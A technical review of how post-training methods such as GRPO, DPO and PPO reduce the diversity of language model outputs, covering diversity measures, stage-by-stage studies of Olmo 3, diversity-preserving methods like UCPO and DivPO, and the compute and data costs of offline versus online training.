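where $\hat p(o)$ is the outcome's share of the sampled group and $\epsilon$ stops very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. Suppose six of eight samples reach one correct outcome and two reach another. Ordinary GRPO makes no update, because all the rewards are equal. With scaling, the rewards are 1.33 and 4, so the common outcome gets an advantage of −0.58 and the rare one +1.73. Sinha and colleagues prove that each outcome's probability is then stable when it is proportional to its reward.

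The test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known set of valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers that each trained model produced, averaged over five runs.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding Boolean rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

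These gains are large, but on the causal task they depended on the group size. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the method recovered 17.6% of the answers with groups of 4, 43.9% with 16 and 25.6% with 32.

Results on drug design are harder to interpret. Inverse probability scaling found 1,580 high-scoring molecules, while REINVENT, a standard method, found 418. But GX-Chen and colleagues had reported 1,614 for REINVENT with the same reward function and threshold, so a weak baseline may explain much of the gain.

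The method needs a program that can tell when two outputs have the same outcome. If every sampled essay counts as a different outcome, the method multiplies all the rewards by the same number, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect. Rewards also need to separate good outcomes from bad ones sharply, since an answer that earns half the reward is meant to appear half as often. Sinha and colleagues say their correction doesn't apply directly to PPO, which relies on a value network.

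### Choosing pairs for variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) leaves the loss alone and changes which pairs the model learns from. The method, DivPO, samples several answers to a prompt and uses reward thresholds to form a set of good answers $Y_c$ and a set of poor ones $Y_r$. Standard practice is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO picks

$$y_c = \arg\max_{y \in Y_c} D(y, Y_c), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y \in Y_r} D(y, Y_r)$$

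where $D$ measures how much an answer differs from the others in its set. If most of the good stories are about Dr Amelia and one is about someone else, the unusual story becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the most typical of the poor ones. The DPO loss then makes the unusual story more likely, at little cost in quality because it has already passed the threshold.

DivPO can only choose among answers the model still writes. The developers of a rival method tested DivPO on three already preference-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it changed the number of distinct answers by 0%, −6% and −4%. Their own method, which also drew candidates from each model's pretrained version, raised the number by 134%, 33% and 44%.

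## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

If the pretrained versions of finished models can produce so many extra answers, later training must have made those answers rare. Researchers have to decide what counts as a different answer before they can measure how much variety this training removed, and at which stage.

### Measures of variety

Per-prompt diversity is the variation among repeated answers to one prompt. Some researchers also measure across-prompt diversity, the variation among answers to different prompts. A model that always writes the same story for a given prompt has no per-prompt diversity, though its stories may differ a great deal from prompt to prompt. If a model writes a new story every time but always opens with rain, it has per-prompt diversity, but the shared opening reduces its across-prompt diversity.

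Lexical diversity is variation in wording, usually measured by counting distinct words and phrases, while semantic diversity is variation in meaning. "The doctor cured her father" and "Thanks to the physician, Dad recovered" use different words but mean almost the same thing. Semantic measures usually convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between pairs of answers. "The policy works" and "the policy doesn't work" often get similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings, so some studies add a classifier that detects contradictions.

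For problems with a checkable answer, pass@k is the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ sampled answers. Researchers usually sample $n$ answers to a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@2 is $1 - 66/120$, or 45%.

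Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. On a test with two problems, this can happen if training makes the model much more reliable on the easy problem but almost unable to solve the hard one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the easy problem in one attempt | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of solving the hard problem in one attempt | 5% | 0.1% |
| pass@1 | 32.5% | 45.1% |
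| pass@10 | 70.1% | 50.5% |
| pass@100 | 99.7% | 54.8% |

The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but a user who can check many answers automatically does better with the untrained model, which in this example is already ahead with three attempts.

Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. It counts a problem as solved whether the model can solve it with one method or ten, and it can rise simply because the model improves at hard problems.

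### The first controlled comparison

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined each stage of RLHF separately. For summarisation, it compared 7-billion-parameter models after supervised fine-tuning with models trained further using PPO. PPO reduced both per-prompt and across-prompt diversity on lexical and semantic measures.

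The PPO models produced less diverse outputs than the fine-tuned ones but performed better on inputs unlike their training data. This advantage tended to grow as the inputs differed more from that data. Kirk and colleagues therefore described a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

The same study, however, found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, another controlled study, found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs. The choice of task and measure can therefore change which stage appears responsible.

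### One model family, stage by stage

Earlier studies disagreed about when in training diversity collapses. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributed the collapse to DPO in narrative writing, the reward stage in creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. To find out why the results differed, they studied Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage.

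They compared 13 versions in total: the pretrained base model and three lines of models descended from it.

- The Think line, which reasons before answering, began with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models. DPO and RL with verifiable rewards followed.
- The Instruct line, which answers directly, used the same three kinds of training. Its fine-tuning data was about as large but came from more sources.
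- The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to RL, with no fine-tuning or DPO.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including summarisation, coding, mathematics, creative writing and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

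| Line | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapses at fine-tuning in Think and at DPO in Instruct. The conclusion about Instruct needs qualifying, because Ai2 started its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model. Diversity fell to 38% of the base model's level in that first round of fine-tuning, rose to 62% when Instruct was fine-tuned on broader data, and fell to 39% with DPO. DPO caused the largest drop after the two lines separated, but the first round of fine-tuning caused the largest drop in Instruct's full training history. Even when the fine-tuned Instruct model is compared directly with the base model, its 38-point loss exceeds the 23-point loss from DPO.

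Reward optimisation can't be the main cause of lost diversity in general, because the largest loss in this family came from imitating examples, a stage with no reward. But reward optimisation can still reduce diversity. DPO removed over a third of the diversity that the Instruct model still had. On GSM8K maths problems, the Instruct model's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, although its average effect across tasks was small. In the Think line, fine-tuning had left little diversity for DPO to remove, so DPO's small effect there is weak evidence of what it would do to a more varied model.

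In this study, the same sequence of methods had different effects on the two lines, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning data. That is plausible, but the lines also differed in starting point, answer format and DPO pairs. A cleaner test would change only the number of models that wrote the fine-tuning examples. Broader data didn't lead to a more diverse finished model here, since Instruct ended with 34% and Think with 38%.

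The RL-Zero figure is weaker evidence than it appears that online RL is harmless to diversity, because these models also improved little on some tasks. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, 93% for the Think model and 80% for the Instruct model. In creative writing, RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's diversity and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, as one would expect if training had barely changed its writing.

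Lexical and semantic diversity could move in opposite directions. On creative writing prompts, the lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the semantic diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A lexical measure alone would have missed that the stories had become much more similar in meaning.

In the Think line, semantic diversity fell most on TruthfulQA (79%), which tests for common misconceptions, and PRISM (78%), a set of prompts about values and controversial topics. These measures show that answers became more similar, but not which viewpoints disappeared.

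Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore the lost diversity, and it lowered accuracy by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a coding test. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before comparing answers, so their measurements don't show how varied the reasoning itself was.

### How much variety should a model have?

The base model may be too varied, so a loss of diversity relative to it is not necessarily a fault. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared models with people. They used the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers.

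Suppose people divide 50%, 30% and 20% between three survey answers, and a model chooses them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. Two randomly chosen people give the same answer with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, and two answers from the model match with probability 0.665. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives a ratio of 1.75. The model is less varied than people when this ratio is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1.

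Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. The smaller Qwen model started closest to that level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it fell again.

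Two complete programs are almost never identical, so for code they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches. The starting models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Qwen models were more varied than those from human programmers, and programs from both Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may have come from mistakes, because the comparison included any model program that Python could parse but only human programs that had passed the tests.

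A theorem in the same paper explains why enough data should help. If $p$ is the human distribution of answers and $q$ the model's, the difference between their collision probabilities is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A forward KL divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1. Because supervised fine-tuning minimises this divergence, a model trained on enough examples becomes as varied as their source.

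This fits the Olmo 3 results, since a model that imitates two related models learns their narrower range instead of the human variety it would regain by imitating thousands of different people. Skobelev and colleagues did not test preference training, so their experiments can't show whether DPO or online RL would undo the correction.

### Default answers and answers on request

Both studies sample a model's default answers, which may understate the range it can give when asked. A model that recommends a meat dish by default has lost little if it readily switches to a vegan one on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training that narrows the default answers also weakens the ability to switch.

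The study used questions about everyday decisions in which two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different reasonable choices. Each training run favoured one side. The study applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama 3.1. At intervals during training, it measured what each model chose by default and whether the model could take either side when explicitly instructed to.

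With all three methods, the models' default answers increasingly took the favoured side, and the models became worse at taking the other side on request. Weaker regularisation made this second effect worse in both DPO and RLHF. The effects extended to topics absent from training and to free-text answers, although the models' ability to argue for the other side in free text declined later than their ability to choose it from a list.

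In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which choice matched the requested value. It much more rarely understood the instruction but refused to follow it. Training only on questions about which value each choice expressed restored much of the lost ability and left the model's default behaviour mostly unchanged.

The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say it isn't meant to represent deployed models. But it shows that a loss of diversity can involve more than a change in which answer comes first. Measurements that use only neutral prompts would miss the difference.

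### Counting only useful answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should count only differences among answers that are good enough to use, because random text would otherwise score as extremely diverse. By that standard, preference training often increases diversity.

The open-ended programming tasks were 108 competition problems with the input format kept and the goal removed, so a model could write any program that processed the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on all the test inputs without errors and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they produced the same outputs. "Effective semantic diversity" is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

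Suppose a base model and a preference-trained model each write 32 programs, and each is scored on the number of different things its valid programs do, as a share of all 32. The base model writes 8 valid programs that all do different things, so it scores 25%. The preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs that do 14 different things, so it scores 44%, even though half of its valid programs are repeats.

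Among valid programs, preference-trained models repeated themselves more than fine-tuned models, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones in total. The increase in distinct valid programs over fine-tuning was large for RL models, but smaller and not statistically significant for DPO models.

Shypula and colleagues found a similar result for 100 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging quality and similarity. But their diversity formula for stories gives quality a lot of weight, because it multiplies the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality scores of both. If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and dissimilarity halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the diversity score rises from 0.13 to 0.32, even though the stories have become much more alike.

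Karouzos and colleagues approached the same question by separating wrong answers from correct ones. When a model stops making mistakes, it loses the variety among those mistakes, which nobody wants. The share of lost diversity that remained when they compared only correct answers depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
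| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the apparent collapse in semantic diversity comes from the removal of errors, although the Think model's correct programs were also more similar in structure. On instruction following, most of the loss is a real reduction in variety.

The right measure depends on the use. A developer who wants as many distinct working programs as possible from 32 attempts should use the quality-adjusted count. A magazine that receives thousands of stories written with the same model needs a measure of how similar the good stories are to each other, because a higher proportion of good stories doesn't make them more varied.

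### Repeated attempts after training with verifiable rewards

In mathematics and coding, the main dispute is whether online RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only to find solutions it could already produce more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained directly from them using GRPO. The coding and vision tests generally started from instruction-tuned models.

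The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than the trained version at $k = 128$. On a harder test, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead but still fell behind as $k$ grew. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell, as in the two-problem example above.

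With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, where each model had 25 such problems, the base model gave at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the base model did so for 5 out of 6 problems, with one ambiguous case excluded, and the trained model for 4 out of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the base models' success, though these samples are small. The coding results support the same conclusion, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

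Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RL with verifiable rewards, as practised in early 2025, made models more efficient without extending what they could solve. The six RL algorithms they tested differed little. They left open whether longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many steps, would do more.

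Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, extended the range of problems solved. Fine-tuning for Olmo 3 Think was also distillation, and it removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity. These results are compatible because a model can learn to solve new problems from a teacher and still give nearly the same answer each time it solves a given problem.

Later papers dispute how general the finding is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title, for training that follows a curriculum. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the collapse to training too much. That would fit the steady fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues observed, and would mean that the loss depends partly on the choice of when to stop training and on which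 data.

Benchmark results also suggest that repeated attempts become less useful. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). On GSM8K, voting (choosing the most common of 16 answers) raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between Olmo 3 RL-Zero and Think with its reasoning switched off, which both had about 49% accuracy on an algebra test. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

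### Recovering pass@k by favouring rare solutions

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tried to keep GRPO's accuracy without its loss of coverage. Their method, UCPO, counters the feedback loop of sampling by training the model towards producing every correct solution equally often.

UCPO keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to a group's correct answers, but shifts more of it to those that the model finds less likely. If there are $n$ correct answers and $\hat q_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ divided by their combined probability, its share is

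$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the method favours rare solutions. Suppose three correct answers have relative probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and $\tau = 0.5$. Each would get a third of the total under GRPO. Under UCPO, the common answers get 24% each and the rare one gets 51%.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition-style maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives average scores.

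| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

With 64 attempts, models trained with UCPO solved 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points more problems. Single-attempt accuracy fell by 2 points for the smallest model and barely changed for the others. The largest gain over GRPO that Lochab and colleagues highlight is 10 points on AIME 2024 with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which amounts to three problems out of 30.

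UCPO raised the share of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that didn't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. The share rose from 0.150 to 0.218 on AIME, a 45% gain, but only from 0.182 to 0.215, or 18%, on average across the benchmarks.

Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the details of UCPO, which beat the best of five other diversity-preserving methods by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on average pass@64, depending on the model. The main comparison has no results for the models before RL, so it can't show whether GRPO lowered pass@64 in these runs, or how much of any lost coverage UCPO restores.

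### Offline against online training

None of these studies trains the same model both offline and online on the same preference data and then measures the diversity of its answers. The evidence on which approach reduces diversity more is therefore limited.

Shypula and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of models trained with DPO and with RL. For code, the RL models had lower lexical diversity and less variety in program structure, but about the same effective semantic diversity. For creative writing, the RL models' stories were more alike in content but scored higher on the quality-adjusted measure. However, the researchers avoided pairing models from different developers, so they appear to have compared Ai2's Tülu 3 models before and after their RL stage. If so, the comparison measures the effect of adding RL after DPO, with different data, and we can't tell from it what would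 have happened if RL had replaced DPO. The Olmo 3 results have the same limitation, since DPO came before RL in both the Think and Instruct lines.

Dierking and colleagues applied DPO and RLHF to similar questions, but they used a different model for each method and warn that their measures of training pressure aren't comparable across methods. In their RLHF runs, they calculated the average reward exactly from the probabilities of the listed choices instead of sampling answers, so the runs lacked the feedback loop that can narrow a model in ordinary online RL.

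*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several offline losses for AI agents using the same collection of successful and failed actions. The paper's own loss, which spreads probability over the successful actions, gave both the highest success rate and the widest range of successful strategies. This suggests that the loss function can matter even when the data doesn't change, but the comparison didn't test whether the source of the answers also matters.

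Tang and colleagues compared the same loss offline and online, which is most of the design needed to test directly whether training on answers sampled during training preserves more variety or removes it faster. The test would also require sampling each finished model many times per prompt and comparing models with equal win rates.

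## What each approach costs in compute and data

Comparing models at equal win rates or equal KL divergence leaves out the compute, data and engineering each run requires. An offline run requires training passes over stored answers, which people or models must have written and ranked beforehand. An online run also requires compute to generate and score answers during training, leaves some hardware idle while it waits, and takes engineering work to keep several systems synchronised.

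### Models in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than keeping it frozen. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and two running averages. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies this rule of thumb to a set-up where every model has 8 billion parameters.

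| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Language model | Reference | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Language model | None | 128 GB |
| PPO | Language model, value network | Reference, reward model | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Language model | Reference, reward model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check and no KL penalty | Language model | None | 128 GB |

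The value network accounts for most of PPO's extra memory because it has to be trained too. When an automatic check supplies the reward and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs no more training memory than the most memory-efficient offline method. Large runs often use this setup. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) leave out the KL penalty in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and cite other large-scale training reports that do the same.

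These figures don't include the copy of the model that generates the answers. That copy needs another 16 GB, plus memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every answer in progress and grows with the number and length of the answers.

### A worked estimate for one prompt

The unit of computation here is one forward pass of the model over one answer. A backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about 2 units. Generating an answer takes about 1 unit, since every token passes through the model once. As an example, GRPO might sample 16 answers per prompt and use an automatic check and no reference model.

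| Step | DPO, 2 answers | GRPO, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0 | 16 |
| Reference model, forward | 2 | 0 |
| Language model, forward | 2 | 16 |
| Language model, backward | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 8 | 64 |

By this count, GRPO uses eight times as much compute per prompt because it uses more answers. Both methods use 4 units per answer. Adding a KL penalty and a reward model of the same size would raise GRPO's total to 96 units per prompt.

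Answer length often affects compute more than the number of answers does. Chat answers in a preference dataset might have 500 tokens each, while a model that reasons before answering might write 8,000. A forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token. If each token needs the equivalent of four forward passes in total, a DPO pair of short answers takes about $6 \times 10^{13}$ operations and 16 long answers in online reinforcement learning take about $8 \times 10^{15}$, or 128 times as many. Most of the gap comes from the task's longer answers, since DPO on 8,000-token answers would also require 16 times as much compute as DPO on 500-token ones.

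The DPO totals leave out the one-off cost of generating the dataset's answers.

### Why generation takes longer than the arithmetic suggests

Generating an 8,000-token answer takes much longer than training on it, because the model generates tokens one at a time, while training can process them all in parallel. To generate each token, the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights and about 40 seconds to generate the whole answer. The training update on the same answer would take about one second.

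Specialised software is good at generating hundreds of answers at once, so that they share each read of the model's weights from memory. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM, a library built for generation, was 12 times as fast as a popular training library at generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model. The advantage grew with model size. Developers therefore usually run generation and training in separate software, often on separate GPUs.

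In recent runs with long answers, most of the hardware generates text.

| Run | Training hardware | Generation hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 2.0 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 8 nodes | 20 nodes | 2.5 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), largest capacities across twelve jobs | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 4.5 |

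Even with this split, Ai2's training GPUs spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. Ai2 estimates that generation used about five times as much GPU capacity as training, adjusted for utilisation. The training code would have limited the run only if generation were more than eight times as fast, so Ai2 left that code unchanged and worked on generation.

With short answers, training can take longer than generation. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, three training GPUs took twice as long over each batch as the single generating GPU. In the standard GRPO runs of Tian and colleagues, generation took 37% to 67% of the total time, depending on the model.

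### Scoring, wasted answers and engineering

Checking a final answer against a known one takes almost no compute, and a reward model needs one forward pass per answer. Scoring takes a lot of compute when a judge writes out its reasoning, a proof checker runs, or a program has to be tested. For software engineering tasks, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) needed an environment that could run hundreds of attempts at once, each in its own sandbox, and execute real tests.

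GRPO makes no update when a prompt's answers all score the same, so the compute spent generating those answers is wasted. This waste grows as the model gets better at solving the prompts. With 16 attempts per prompt, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets every attempt right in 19% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 85%. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any prompt once the model solved it at least 90% of the time, which raised the performance their runs eventually approached.

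Engineering work is harder to measure in GPU-hours. Training and generation software can give slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the probability ratio that PPO and GRPO rely on. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the estimated ceiling on the share of problems solved from 52% to 61%. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, add another mismatch because the training and generation software may choose different parts. Instella-MoE's developers had to record the choices made during generation and replay them in training. Scale also caused problems for Nemotron, whose runs failed intermittently at about 1,000 GPUs in ways that smaller jobs had not.

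An offline run avoids nearly all of this, because it has only one system to keep working.

### Timing offline and online runs in one framework

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reports about 240 runs in oxRL, a framework that uses the same code for model loading, data handling and evaluation across 51 algorithms. The runs used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and took about 235 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly $700 at $3 per GPU-hour.

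The models were trained on GSM8K. Offline methods used preference pairs built from the models' own answers, and supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's solutions. KTO is an offline method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The online method was SGRPO, a version of GRPO with four answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in the required format.

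| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

At the smallest size, online training took 183 minutes, about 46 times as long as the 4 minutes the best offline methods took. It also ran on two GPUs instead of one, so it used about 90 times as many GPU-hours. It scored 2 points less than IPO, though that difference could be noise on 1,319 problems.

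At 1.5 billion parameters, the online method scored 8.9 points higher than DPO and 3.6 higher than supervised fine-tuning. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to provide useful feedback for its own training. Training took about 84 minutes, compared with 14 for fine-tuning and 20 for DPO, and used about 12 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning and 8 times as many as DPO.

The online run on the larger model took less than half as long as the one on the smaller model, and Li doesn't explain why, so the drop from 46 to 6 times the duration of fine-tuning isn't good evidence of a trend. The offline timings are also odd, with DPO taking 20 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters, 13 minutes at 3 billion and about 6 hours at 7 billion.

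The online lead also disappeared on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, with SGRPO fourth. That 0.5-point spread is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.6 points. None of the models had trained on MATH, so the result shows that the advantage didn't transfer, but not how much online training on MATH would have helped. On three tests of general reasoning and knowledge, every method stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model.

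Li then compared plain DPO with 19 other offline losses, with five runs each at 1.5 billion parameters. None beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

That conclusion is too strong. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO but still missed the corrected significance threshold. The standard error of that difference is about 1 point, so five runs couldn't reliably detect a gain of a point or two. SimPO ran with $\beta = 0.1$, far below the values of 2 and above that Meng and colleagues used. The paper also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended at identical values in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the spread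 in their accuracy.

At 7 billion parameters the offline ranking reversed, with SimPO first and supervised fine-tuning last. These runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but LoRA and full training differed little in a test at 3 billion parameters. Formatting explains part of the reversal. When Li accepted correct answers in any format, DPO led with 85.0%, SimPO fell to fourth of the five methods with 81.0%, and supervised fine-tuning was still last.

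The study is a preprint by one author on one model family, with no online runs above 1.5 billion parameters. The 8.9-point lead it reports is for the best of three online losses. Another, CISPO, scored 5% at the same size, although Khatri and colleagues chose a loss of that name for their largest runs. Li's batches were far smaller and the two implementations differ, so the low score probably reflects the set-up more than the loss.

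### Fewer judgements, more generation

GSM8K's labels are free. When people or expensive models have to judge the answers, an online run may save enough on data to offset its extra computing costs. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LIONs* with Gemma 2B, using DPO throughout. The scores are win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 user requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Win rate |
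|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.8% |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7% |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9% |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 1,000 online | 12.7% |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 5,000 online | 13.4% |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 10,000 online | 14.6% |

Training on 10,000 online pairs improved the model about as much as training on 90,000 additional offline pairs. Including the shared first stage, the online approach used 20,000 pairs, a fifth of the 100,000 used offline. For each online pair, the model wrote five answers, and a small ranking model, Pair-RM, picked the best and the worst.

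In this case the online route may have needed less computation. By the estimate above, and if each run uses each pair once, 100,000 offline pairs require 800,000 units. The online route needs 80,000 for its offline pairs and 130,000 for its online pairs, plus the computation for the judge. Generation takes more time than its share of the arithmetic suggests, but this is unlikely to cancel a fourfold difference when a 2-billion-parameter model generates short answers.

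The saving is less certain than it appears in the table. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.6 points, so the gain from online training is barely distinguishable from noise. The online prompts were all general requests from UltraFeedback, while 28% of the offline pairs were Reddit summaries, which are less relevant to a chat benchmark. Pair-RM had itself been trained on preference data. All the online answers came from the model produced by offline training, so this was a single round of iterative DPO.

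The benefit was limited to chat. On a group of knowledge and reasoning tests, the online model scored 55.3, the same as before its online stage, while the model trained on 100,000 offline pairs scored 56.0. Yu and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to learn new facts from its own answers.

Whether the exchange saves money depends on who provides the comparisons. If a human comparison costs 50 cents, avoiding 80,000 of them saves $40,000, enough for about 13,000 GPU-hours at Li's price. With a free public dataset, using fewer comparisons saves no money. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction in comparisons is therefore most valuable to a developer who has to pay people for new ones.

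### Writing and training at the same time

If generation and training alternate on separate GPUs, one group is always idle. The standard remedy, described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), is for the generating GPUs to produce the next batch with the weights they already have while the trainer updates the model on the current batch. The trainer therefore receives answers generated with weights that are one update old.

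If generation takes 6 minutes per batch and training takes 4, alternating them takes 10 minutes per update and overlapping them takes 6. Overlap alone can at most double the speed, which happens when both take equally long.

Noukhovitch and colleagues used this arrangement to train Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot with online DPO. Training took 38% less time than in the alternating version, and both models won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. On GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter model, the arrangement cut training from 218 minutes to 129 with no loss of accuracy. However, their alternating chatbot run left GPUs idle by design, and they concede that well-optimised software for alternating runs would probably beat their set-up.

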